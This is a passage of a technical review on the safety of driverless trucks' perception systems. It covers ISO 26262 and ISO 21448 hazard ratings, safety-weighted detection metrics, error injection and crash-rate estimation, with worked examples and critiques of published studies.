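Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic for vehicles with nobody aboard. Many highway hazards of a driverless truck will be both S3 and C3, so only exposure distinguishes them. The usual approach is to assume C3 throughout, which makes the ratings less informative but errs on the side of safety.

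### Collision speed and SAE J2980

The examples in ISO 26262 link severity to speed only loosely. They rate a car's collision with another car as S1 at "very low" speed, S2 at "low" speed and S3 at "medium" speed. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015), known as J2980, offers a more detailed method, with example speed ranges for different types of collision.

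Such ranges come from injury data. On the rough curve given earlier for rear-end crashes between cars, the risk of serious injury passes 10% at an impact speed of about 55 mph, so S2 would begin there. A loaded truck causes the same delta-v at about 29 mph. These figures illustrate the method and are not J2980's own. If raters applied a car-to-car range to the truck, they would rate a 40 mph impact as S1, but that impact changes the struck car's velocity by 38 mph and belongs in S2 or S3.

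SAE International's J2980 originally covered only passenger cars up to 3.5 metric tons, and the 2018 edition kept that limit. The scope of the 2023 edition drops the weight limit but does not mention trucks. It covers collisions caused by systems that control a vehicle's motion, including braking. A truck maker can follow the method but should check the speed ranges against crashes involving heavy trucks, preferably using delta-v.

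### When nothing has broken

A radar filter that discards stationary objects may be working as designed when it removes a stopped car. This kind of miss therefore falls under ISO 21448 (SOTIF) instead of ISO 26262. SOTIF also covers hazards from foreseeable misuse, as Rau, Becker and Brewer note in *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*.

ISO 21448 defines two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification means the designers left something out of the requirements, as Uber did with pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the difficulty Ford described in confirming a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Triggering conditions are the circumstances that expose either kind of weakness.

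Engineers again start with the function and its hazards, and they can often reuse the list from ISO 26262. They then check only whether each hazard could injure someone (severity above S0) and whether people might fail to avoid it (controllability above C0). If both are true, the hazard stays in the analysis, but it gets no ASIL.

The team then looks for weaknesses and triggering conditions that could cause the hazard. It estimates the risk and compares it with an acceptance criterion, such as the crash rate of human drivers. If the risk is too high, the team changes the design or restricts where the vehicle may operate, then reassesses the risk. The team continues this work after release, because the vehicle may encounter conditions in traffic that nobody had considered.

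The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose a truck misses unlit motorcycles at night. The scenario is in area 3 until engineers discover the weakness, which moves it to area 2. If they improve the detector and tests confirm the fix, it moves to area 1. Engineers search for undiscovered weaknesses through structured analysis, simulation and road tests.

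### The Volpe Center's highway analysis

Becker and colleagues worked through these steps at the Volpe Center, a US government transportation research centre. They applied the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, which covered Levels 1 and 2, to a generic Level 3 system in a light vehicle. The system kept its lane and changed lanes on divided highways. They did not simulate or test the system.

One analysis paired four hazards, such as leaving the lane or moving into an occupied space, with types of road and lane to make 20 hazardous events. It rated severity by checking whether comparable crashes in US data from 2015 had injured anyone. Seven events had no matching data, so their severity rating was based on judgement or the type of crash. For controllability, the analysis assumed that the driver was not paying attention and could not step in. All 20 events met the criteria for staying in the analysis.

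The team then listed 59 triggering events linked to the system's limits and 22 linked to misuse. Several resemble the misses described earlier:

- The radar may not detect something with a thin profile, such as a motorcycle.
- The tracking software may delete an object too early or never confirm it.
- When two vehicles are close together and one moves away, the software may delete the one that remains.
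- The software may track a truck's cab but not its flatbed trailer.

The third item could apply when a car swerves around a stopped one, as in Philadelphia.

To find triggering events, the team compiled 210 variables, many of them from the coding manuals for US fatal crashes. These led the team to ask about crosswinds, swerving trailers and people without lights. The analysis produced 126 possible countermeasures, such as slowing down to give the driver more time to take over. It left many values unspecified, including the takeover time, because they depend on the actual vehicle.

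The analysis covers steering but not braking for obstacles. For the truck, a team would have to add "does not brake for an obstacle in its lane" and repeat the process. It would also have to decide how much testing is enough. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed considered that question unresolved and doubted that anyone could find every unknown unsafe scenario. Changing the design can also create new unsafe scenarios, so the team may have to start the search again.

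ISO (2022) kept the four areas in the full standard, ISO 21448. The standard now covers driverless vehicles, but each developer must still justify its own tests and acceptance criteria.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

A learned detector gets much of its behaviour from data, so engineers can't tell from its code whether the training set had too few motorcycles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with this problem. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 when a safety-related part contains an AI model whose behaviour could contribute to the risk.

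Developers who follow it write safety requirements for the model and link each one to requirements for the data. For example, if the detector must confirm a stopped motorcycle from 134 m at night, the training and test sets must both include motorcycles at that distance in the dark. Developers check the data for gaps, test the model on its own and inside the vehicle, and monitor it in use. They must approve a modified model again before putting it back on the road.

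*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make a general requirement measurable, using the example of software that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-free driving is allowed. The paper first requires several kinds of sensors, then sets limits on errors. For instance, if the software's confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin slowing within 100 milliseconds.

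Setting consistent numerical requirements is difficult. The same example requires at least 99% of classifications to be correct and allows no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software updates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept, and a real project would have to define what counts as one error.

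### How reliable the ratings are

Polinori and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are subjective. Some of their own are hard to defend. They rated a loss of braking in the lead truck S3, E1 and C2, which gives QM. But in their table of examples, braking is E4, because drivers brake on almost every trip, and brake failure is C3. With S3, those ratings would give ASIL D. The E1 rating seems to reflect how rarely brakes fail, which exposure is supposed to leave out.

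They rated the hazards again after adding safety measures. They lowered the exposure rating for an unexpected stop in traffic from E3 to E2, although better sensors and driver training do not make traffic stop less often. They labelled the remaining risk from road debris ASIL B, but the classes they assigned (S2, E2 and C2) give QM.

Rating hazards this way is useful because other people can check the result. These problems are visible only because Polinori and colleagues published every class instead of just stating that the truck was safe. Under ISO 26262, raters should also choose the higher class when in doubt. J2980 gives them a shared method, as do the Chinese guidelines in the Standardization Administration of PRC's *Road vehicles* (2022), which took effect in July 2023.

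SOTIF has a different weakness, in that its first test treats a crash that might bruise someone the same as one that would probably kill them, and ISO 21448 gives little detailed guidance on evaluating severity beyond that. This matters for perception errors because their effect depends on how long they last. A truck travelling at 60 mph with a camera running at ten frames a second loses 2.7 m of braking distance if it misses a stopped car in one frame. If it misses the car in every frame, it hits the car at full speed.

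A low threshold at this stage stops a team from dropping a hazard because the situation seems rare, and the team can consider severity again when it sets its acceptance criteria. But if 20 hazards all meet the threshold, the team still has to find its own way of deciding which to work on first.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn against treating a QM rating as proof that a part is harmless. In their example, the software locates a car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The software offers hands-free driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rated this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which makes it QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability require further assessment.

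The example is hypothetical, and the remaining risk is assumed to be too high rather than measured. It shows how a QM part could contribute to a serious crash, but not how often that would happen. Defenders of the QM rating can also reply that the rating only covers malfunctions and that ISO 21448 already requires a separate check. But a company might skip that check because the part has no ASIL.

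Even a driverless truck could use a QM detector. ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, one of which may be QM if the other meets ASIL D in full. A learned detector could be the QM part, while a simpler program that meets ASIL D checks the lidar data for obstacles. This works only if the two do not fail together. If both depend on the same lidar and its pulses pass between the rungs of a ladder, both may miss it.

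Koopman and Widen object to the definition of safety behind the ratings. They point out that ISO 26262 requires engineers to reduce the risk of each hazard but does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. If 200 separate hazards each cause one crash per billion miles, the vehicle crashes once every five million miles.

They also argue that the definitions leave out harm not caused by a crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. None definitively led to an injury, but people can die when an ambulance or fire engine is delayed. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot determine what to do may avoid a collision but block the street. A driverless truck that stopped this way on a highway would be an obstacle for everyone behind it.

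Narrow definitions make the work manageable. Engineers can estimate the injury from a 60 mph collision much more easily than the effect of a blocked street, and a manufacturer can take responsibility for its brakes more easily than for a city's traffic. Koopman and Widen do not want to discard the existing methods, and they keep their proposed definitions close to the current ones. UL 4600 already covers some of what they want, including the vehicle's overall risk.

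## Scoring which perception errors matter

The ISO 26262 ratings apply to hazards of the whole vehicle, but a test drive produces thousands of separate perception errors, most of them harmless. Engineers need to find the few that could have led to a crash, and the usual scores for comparing detectors don't identify them.

### Precision and recall

To score a detector, engineers compare its output with labels that mark the real objects in the recorded data. A reported object that matches a label is a true positive (TP). An unmatched report is a false positive (FP), and an unmatched label is a false negative (FN). Then

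precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision (P) is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real objects that it finds. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only if both are high.

Suppose a truck passes a rest area at 60 mph. Nineteen cars are parked there and one has stopped in the truck's lane. Two detectors each find 19 of the 20 cars, with no false detections.

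| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 97% | 97% |
| Car it misses | Parked 30 m from the road | Stopped in the lane |
| Result if the miss lasts | None | Collision at 60 mph |

Average precision has the same weakness, because it summarises precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds. A simple improvement is to calculate recall only for objects in the truck's path, which gives detector A 100% and detector B 0%. Safety-aware scores refine this idea by estimating how much each error matters.

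### Weighting errors by distance, speed and damage

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, start with an ordinary measure of detection quality and multiply it by penalties:

score = detection quality × damage factor × time factor

An object counts as safety-critical if it will come too close to the vehicle within the time the vehicle needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. If the detector misses such an object, the damage factor depends on the estimated impact speed and on whether the object is a vehicle or an unprotected person. It is 0.9 if the collision would do almost no harm, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. The time factor falls as the system takes longer to detect critical objects.

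In one street scene from the KITTI driving data set, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. It missed a cyclist on a collision course, which Volk and colleagues had created by raising the speeds in the recording, and this made the damage factor and the whole score zero. In a simulated motorway scene, a detector that found only 4% of the objects scored 0.19, while one that found 23% scored 0.14, because the first found more of the objects that mattered for a collision. Both scores are in the lowest of five bands, which indicates a high risk of death.

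A factor of zero hides differences between bad systems, since missing one cyclist and missing ten give the same result. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a more gradual scale. They give each object a weight

W = C × I

where C is criticality (how necessary it is to detect the object) and I is the severity of a collision with it. Both run from 0 to 1.

Severity comes from injury-risk curves. For a pedestrian of age A hit at V km/h, the probability of death is

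1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

For a 40-year-old, this gives about 44% at 43 mph and 2% at 26 mph. Those are the speeds at which the loaded truck and the car in the earlier examples hit an object they confirm at 50 m. EPSM then adds the risk of serious injury and converts the results to severities of 0.79 and 0.48. Like the earlier pedestrian curves, this curve doesn't cover heavy trucks.

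Criticality depends partly on the time to collision (TTC), in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

This is close to 1 at one second and close to 0 at four. A truck at 60 mph is 3.4 seconds from a stopped car 90 m ahead, which gives a criticality of only 0.07. Yet the truck must detect the car by then to stop in time. EPSM also calculates how soon and how closely the two will pass each other, and uses the highest resulting value. A stopped car in the truck's lane therefore gets a criticality near 1 at any distance. But the published formula, taken literally, also gives nearly 1 to a car parked 30 m off the road when the truck is one second from passing it. At that moment, the formula would barely distinguish detector A from detector B.

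The score for a whole scene gives extra weight to the worst errors:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here w₀ and c₀ are the weight and criticality of the worst miss. Suppose a system misses a stopped car with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, and detects four other cars with a criticality of 0.1 each. Its recall is 80%, but if detected objects have zero weight, its score is 1 − 14.4/16.7 = 0.14.

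In one of Gamerdinger and colleagues' test scenes, the system failed to detect a car approaching an intersection from the left. The safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the two vehicles converged, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 159 crash scenarios, recall averaged 95% and the object score averaged 0.70, with a minimum object score of 0.02. The detections came from a statistical sensor model with a range of 50 m, so the tests show how the score behaves but not how safe any real detector is. EPSM also scores lane detection and combines the two results, because a vehicle that misjudges its lane may steer towards an object it has missed.

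### Braking and steering effort

A score of 0.14 has no direct physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer to avoid a missed object. If the object is stationary or moving at a steady speed, the necessary braking is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

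where Δv is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. This is the stopping-distance formula solved for deceleration. The full method also allows for an object that is speeding up or slowing down. The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest value of a while the system is missing the object.

If a vehicle travelling at 60 mph fails to detect a stopped car in its lane until the distance in the first column, the MDR is:

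| Distance | MDR | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.9 m/s² | Safe |
| 150 m | 2.5 m/s² | Moderate |
| 100 m | 3.9 m/s² | Moderate |
| 80 m | 5.0 m/s² | Critical |
| 50 m | 8.6 m/s² | Imminent |

Kaul and colleagues set the boundaries between the zones at 2, 4 and 6 m/s². These suit a car better than a loaded truck, which can brake at only about 4.7 m/s² and so could not brake hard enough for the upper part of the critical zone. Trucks would need lower boundaries. The distances also depend heavily on speed. When the automated vehicle is travelling at 60 mph, a stopped car leaves the safe zone once it is closer than about 188 m, compared with 23 m at 20 mph.

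Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) measures the steering needed. If the vehicle has to move sideways by Δy metres in T seconds, then

LEA = 2Δy / T²

A truck 2.6 m wide heading straight for a car 1.8 m wide has to move 2.7 m sideways to pass it with half a metre to spare. With 1.6 seconds left after the reaction time, it needs a lateral acceleration of 2.1 m/s², which is just inside the critical zone for steering. The formula leaves out the time needed to straighten up again and whether the next lane is empty. Kaul and colleagues cap LEA at 5 m/s², above the roughly 4.2 m/s² at which the loaded truck in the earlier rollover example tips over.

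For a false detection, False Speed Reduction is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by how long the error lasts. In one recording, a non-existent object stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds, which added up to 7.2 m/s (16 mph) of needless slowing. One system falsely detected 36,239 cars and another 40,172, but the first system's errors would have caused about 50% more needless braking because they lasted longer.

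### What the nuScenes results imply

Kaul and colleagues tested three perception systems on nuScenes, a data set of city driving. They grouped errors into tracks, each covering one object over time. By the braking measure, 70–84% of the missed tracks were in the safe zone.

A plain count of missed objects therefore greatly overstates how many need urgent attention, at least in city traffic. The share of misses that are not urgent would probably be lower on a highway, because the required braking rises with the square of the closing speed. A miss that requires 1 m/s² of braking in town would require more than 4 m/s² at twice the closing speed and the same distance.

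About 90% of the missed cars that the braking measure rated critical were off the vehicle's path, more than 1.75 m to the side. Half of them were over 20 m away. They received high ratings because the method first applies a deliberately loose filter, which only checks whether the two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds. The filter uses no map or lane information, so an oncoming car on the far side of the road can pass it and then get a high MDR because the closing speed is high.

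The number of critical misses is therefore an upper limit. The three systems missed 10,671 car tracks, and 2,379 of those had an MDR of at least 4 m/s². If 90% of those 2,379 were off the path, about 240 would remain, or roughly 2% of all the missed tracks, and engineers could review them first.

Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that predicts a single path for each vehicle. It reduced the number of critical misses, including trucks, from 2,946 to 47. Some of the discarded cases may have been dangerous, such as when another driver was about to turn into the vehicle's path. The two numbers differ so much that neither is a reliable count of near-crashes. A filter that used lanes and likely routes should give a more reliable count.

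The ranking of the systems also depends on which error matters most. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, had by far the fewest false car tracks (3,440) but the highest number of critical missed cars (919). This may only reflect the confidence threshold, which was the same for all three systems even though a given confidence value doesn't mean the same thing in each.

### Whether the error changes the plan

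A missed car straight ahead matters less if the automated vehicle was about to take the next exit. Plan-based scores account for this by comparing what the vehicle does, or risks, with and without the error.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a monitor that compares the scene the system perceived with a plausible corrected one. It predicts many possible futures for both scenes, keeping the vehicle's plan the same, and gives each future a cost that rises as a collision gets closer. If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the corrected one, the relative risk is

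R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

This is the probability that the corrected scene is dangerous when the perceived one looks safe. Engineers can set the threshold θ so that 99% of the futures in the perceived scene have a cost of at most θ.

Suppose the system misses a stopped car in its lane. The lane looks empty, so nearly all predicted costs are low. If adding the car raises the cost above θ in 970 of 1,000 futures, R is about 0.97. If the missed car is parked well off the road, adding it barely changes the costs, and R stays near 0.01. The monitor raises an alarm when R exceeds 0.9 with 90% confidence.

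Antonante and colleagues designed 100 test scenarios using the nuPlan driving data set, and 24 of them ended in a collision. With its best settings, the monitor gave an alarm in 22 of those and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones. A method based on the assumption that other road users might steer towards the vehicle gave an alarm in 23 of the collision scenarios but also in 71 of the harmless ones, so a vehicle using it would have to slow down or stop constantly.

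The median alarm came 3.0 seconds before impact. A truck at 60 mph covers 81 m in that time and needs 90 m to stop, so the same warning would come too late for it to stop. The test was also easier than real driving, because the corrected scenes used the objects' true positions with a little added noise. On the road, the monitor would have to infer what was missing, for example from a radar detection that the fusion software had rejected.

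Later work shows that finding a missed object can even make the driving worse. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) compare a detector's results at low and high image resolution and calculate

V = L(cheap) − L(full)

L is the loss from the driving decision that follows each result, so V is positive if the better images lead to a better decision. In two nuScenes frames, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed, which improved recall in both. In one frame, the bus was in the vehicle's path, and the controller correctly slowed down. In the other, the bus was outside the path, but the position estimated from the camera image was inside it, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

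The high-resolution detector changed the braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8%. Cong and Luong also compared V with four measures of how much perception improved. In frames where both changed, V and the perception measure pointed in opposite directions 25–51% of the time. The value of a detection also depends on the planner, since the same change in perception can help one planner and harm another.

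### How long the error lasts

A vehicle can make up for a single missed frame by braking slightly harder. If the misses continue, it eventually cannot brake hard enough to compensate.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) builds this into the SOTIF analysis. In its STEAM model, a hazardous error sequence is a series of errors over time that causes hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake. Engineers start with the collision they want to prevent and work out how long the vehicle can go without braking. They then trace this limit back through the planner and the tracking software to the detector.

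In one example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. It plans to brake gently at 1 m/s² but can brake at up to 8 m/s². During an interruption, it stops braking and may speed up again.

| Total interruption | Worst possible severity |
|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision |
| 1.97–2.29 s | S0 |
| 2.29–2.76 s | S1 |
| 2.76–3.57 s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | S3 |

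These limits assume that the interruption comes at the worst moment, so an interruption longer than 1.97 seconds may still be harmless. A single gap of 2.39 seconds can lead to an impact at 6 m/s (13 mph), while in another case two gaps totalling 4 seconds led to the same impact speed. The severity classes are also cautious, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the whole impact speed as delta-v, although in a collision between two equally heavy cars, each car's delta-v would be about half the impact speed.

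A truck at highway speed has less time to recover. In the earlier example of the stopped motorcycle, it could lose only 1.6 seconds.

Tracking software can bridge short gaps by keeping an object on its list until the detector has missed it several times in a row. Suppose a tracker drops an object after five consecutive misses, and the detector misses a stopped car in 20 of 100 frames. Recall is 80% regardless of when the misses occur. The tracker never loses the car if the misses are evenly spread, but if they are consecutive, the car disappears from the list for 16 frames. At ten frames per second, a truck at 60 mph travels 43 m in that time. Consecutive misses are realistic because causes such as glare or an unfamiliar shape often last longer than one frame.

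### Injecting errors in simulation

Engineers can also find out which errors matter by introducing them deliberately and counting the collisions. Nascimento and colleagues did this in their simulated intersection, where the automated vehicle had to find a gap between five crossing cars that had the right of way. They injected six kinds of error and varied how often the errors occurred and whether they lasted.

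The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of a collision with injected errors divided by the odds without them. The odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision. Only about 1% of the drives without injected errors ended in a collision, so an odds ratio of 5 means that about 5% of the drives with injected errors did.

| Injected error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
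| Missed detection | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Error in direction | 2.52 |
| Object that isn't there | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Error in distance | 1.46 (not significant) |

One of the crossing cars disappeared from the data in the missed-detection runs, and every car within a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide disappeared in the blind-region runs. The uncertainty ranges for the two results overlap almost completely, so the study doesn't show which error is worse, but both clearly led to more collisions than the other errors.

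The effect of an error also depended on which car it involved. Removing or inventing the first crossing car raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while doing the same with the third reduced them to about a quarter of the normal level. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference to the odds, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them.

Errors that lasted for the whole drive had an odds ratio of 3.86, compared with 2.34 for intermittent ones. The true effect of a lasting error is probably larger, because the software decided only once per drive whether to inject it, with a probability between 1% and 50%. About four in five of these drives therefore contained no injected error. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the errors actually occurred.

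The smallest gap to another car also indicated danger. Errors in distance did not significantly increase collisions, but they reduced the average smallest gap by 1.5 m, from 8.6 m. In heavier traffic, that reduction might have led to crashes.

Distance errors could matter much more on a highway, because they directly affect when a truck starts to brake. In the simulation, the crossing cars travelled at no more than 34 mph, and the vehicle's simple planner only chose when to cross.

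### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests used city driving. The main nuScenes sample in Cong and Luong's study had no night or rain scenes, and the detection range in the EPSM tests was shorter than a loaded truck's stopping distance at 60 mph. Volk and colleagues simulated their motorway scene. Ghilotti and colleagues' truck recordings have labels beyond 250 m on highways, so they would be a better basis for scoring an automated truck.

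Plan-based scores also apply only to the planner used to calculate them. If a developer changes the planner, a previously harmless error may become dangerous even though the detector is the same. The braking measure avoids this problem but doesn't show what the vehicle would have done. A team can use both by searching a large set of recordings for misses with a high MDR, then simulating those scenes with the planner it intends to use. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for this kind of screening, not for certifying that a vehicle is safe.

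The labels limit what any of these scores can measure. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if its reported position is more than 2 m from the labelled one, so a car reported 2.1 m out of place may get the same MDR as one the system never detected. If nobody labelled a ladder on the road, a detector loses no points for missing it, but detecting it counts as a false positive and any braking for it counts as needless. Tuning a system to improve such a score could therefore make the system worse at detecting debris. Antonante and colleagues' monitor doesn't need labels while the vehicle is driving, but it needs at least one part of the perception system to have perceived the scene correctly.

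## Estimating crash frequency and deciding what is acceptable

Scores for individual errors help engineers choose what to fix first. Before a company sends out a truck with nobody aboard, it also has to estimate how often the remaining errors will end in a crash and decide whether that rate is low enough.

### The crash-rate equation

A missed object leads to a crash only if it is in the truck's way, the miss lasts too long and nothing else prevents the collision. The estimate multiplies these together:

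crash rate = rate of critical situations × chance of a lasting miss in one × chance that nothing else prevents the collision

If a critical situation, such as a stopped car in the truck's lane, occurs once per 1,000 hours and the target is at most one crash per 10 million hours, then no more than 1,000/10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, of these situations can end in a crash. That fraction is the chance that the perception system misses the car multiplied by the chance that a miss leads to a crash. The system could therefore miss one stopped car in 1,000 if something else prevented nine out of ten of the resulting collisions. Without that backup, it could miss only one in 10,000.

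At 60 mph, 10 million hours is 600 million miles. A truck that covers 120,000 miles a year drives for 2,000 hours, so it would meet two critical situations a year and crash on average once every 5,000 years. But Financial Express reports that Aurora wants more than 30,000 trucks on the road by 2030. A fleet of 30,000 would drive 60 million hours and have about six of these crashes a year.

In driver assistance, the last factor depends mainly on the driver, and the BlueCruise crashes show how relying on the driver can fail. A driverless truck has to rely on a backup detector, room to steer around the object, or chance.

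In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the version that BMW used for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They multiply the rate of a scenario by the chances of hazardous behaviour, a collision and an injury, then add up the results for all scenarios. For situations that last, such as following another vehicle, they use the share of driving time instead of the scenario's rate. If a lorry spends 40% of its driving time following other vehicles and fails to brake properly once per million hours of following, the failure rate is 0.4 per million hours of driving.

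The answer also depends on what counts as critical. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts a hazard whenever two vehicles on a German motorway could collide within five seconds, under pessimistic assumptions about how each might change speed. By that definition, a hazard occurs about every 18 seconds, or nearly 200 times an hour. At that rate, achieving one crash per 10 million hours would require a combined chance of failure of about 1 in 2 billion.

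Both starting points can be valid. Most of the 18-second hazards would end harmlessly even if the system missed them, so the last factor in the equation is much smaller. The rate of situations and the chance of a miss should be based on the same definition.

### Linking perception errors to collisions

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked out such an estimate for highways at Intel and Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. MTBF is the mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. Their basic formula is

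λ = λₚ × pₛ

where λₚ is the rate of perception errors and pₛ is the chance of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. They estimated pₛ from drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, counting the time when the vehicle ahead was braking or was slower and less than five seconds away.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
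| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. To keep collisions to one per million hours, the system could have at most one severe miss per 200,000 hours. Human drivers on German motorways had one severe accident per 130,000 hours in 2019, assuming an average speed of 100 km/h.

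Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, from a real detector's misses to a collision rate. They tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of recordings and found severe misses in 17 frames, or 12.1 per hour. Combined with the motorway data, that gives a collision about every 25 minutes. The result is weak evidence about commercial systems, because they chose an academic detector with a recall of about 90% to illustrate the method and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

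It does show how much the estimate depends on what is counted. The 17 frames came from only three misses. Counting misses instead of frames gives 2.1 misses per hour and a collision about every 2.3 hours, more than five times the interval calculated from frames.

Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each frame as a new situation. It therefore counts one 500-frame miss the same as 100 five-frame misses, even though a truck could make up for each of the short misses but not for the long one.

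The requirement of one miss per 200,000 hours also assumes that the miss rate doesn't change with speed. Oboril and colleagues argue that a sensor's chance of missing an object at a given distance is the same at any speed. A faster vehicle has to detect objects farther away, where misses are more common, but the researchers consider the assumption reasonable because an automated vehicle should never drive so fast that it needs to detect objects beyond its sensors' range.

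The assumption that errors and dangerous situations are independent is harder to defend. A stopped car is more dangerous than a moving one and also harder for many systems to confirm. In this example, all figures are assumptions:

| | Moving vehicle ahead | Stopped vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 9,999 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a lasting miss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
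| Chance that a miss causes a crash | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Crashes per billion encounters | 10 | 500 |

The true total is 510 crashes per billion encounters, but engineers would get about 12 if they multiplied the average chance of a miss by the average chance of a crash. They can avoid this error by splitting the calculation by situation, as the full version of the Intel and Mobileye model allows, provided they know which situations to separate.

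### Fast roads and intersections

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) compared the harm from the same failure in different places. They modelled a journey as a series of states, each defined by the car's speed (fast or slow), its location (at an intersection or between intersections) and whether it needs to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states.

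The researchers then assumed that the perception system overlooks one hazard in 1,000, and let it fail in only one kind of driving at a time. At high speeds, the failures caused more serious accidents in free driving than at intersections, but at low speeds, failures at intersections did more harm. When the system could fail in every kind of driving, the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of nonstop driving, was about 1 in 1,000.

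Frequency probably explains much of the difference. In the recordings, fast cars began braking 2,870 times while driving freely and only twice inside an intersection. These counts leave out cars that started to brake as they entered an intersection. Popov and colleagues conclude that, in their example, a developer should first improve perception in fast, free driving.

That conclusion is relevant to highway trucks, but "fast" in the study means above 15 m/s (34 mph), and the recordings only go up to 80 km/h (50 mph). The model also covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and assumes that all slow collisions are minor, so it can't show how dangerous a slow vehicle is to a pedestrian.

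Planner failures also raised the risk. When the planner failed to respond properly to detected hazards at an assumed rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours exceeded 3%. Popov and colleagues varied these failure values to see their effect and did not measure them on a real vehicle, so the result doesn't show that planners are a bigger problem than detectors.

In the 2022 version, Popov and colleagues varied how long the system overlooked a hazard and saw no visible effect on safety. This finding also needs care, because their model gives an overlooked hazard the same chance of ending in an accident however long the delay. At highway speed, though, the delay determines whether the vehicle can stop and, if not, how hard it hits.

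### Errors that happen together

Multiplying small chances produces very small numbers, and these are right only if the failures are independent. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, in which the vehicle brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the chances of a miss as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss is

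p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

which comes to about 1 in 90,000. To support the same estimate by testing the complete vehicle, engineers would need around 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

Werling and colleagues present the independence of sensor failures as a simplification for a first analysis. A shared cause can undo most of the gain from redundant sensors. Suppose each of three sensors misses one pedestrian in 1,000, but all the misses happen in the 1% of encounters with heavy spray, where each sensor misses one in ten. If the misses were independent overall, at least two sensors would fail together in about three of every million encounters. With spray as the shared cause, at least two fail together in 280 of every million, even if the sensors miss independently of each other within the spray.

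Rain can also affect separate parts of the crash-rate equation at once. Werling and colleagues point out that it shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery. The loaded truck in the earlier examples needs 90 m to stop on a dry road and 116 m on a wet one. If its detection distance is 130 m in dry weather and 100 m in rain, it can stop on the dry road but not on the wet one. An estimate that treated detection and braking as unrelated would pair many of the short detection distances with dry-road braking and predict too few crashes.

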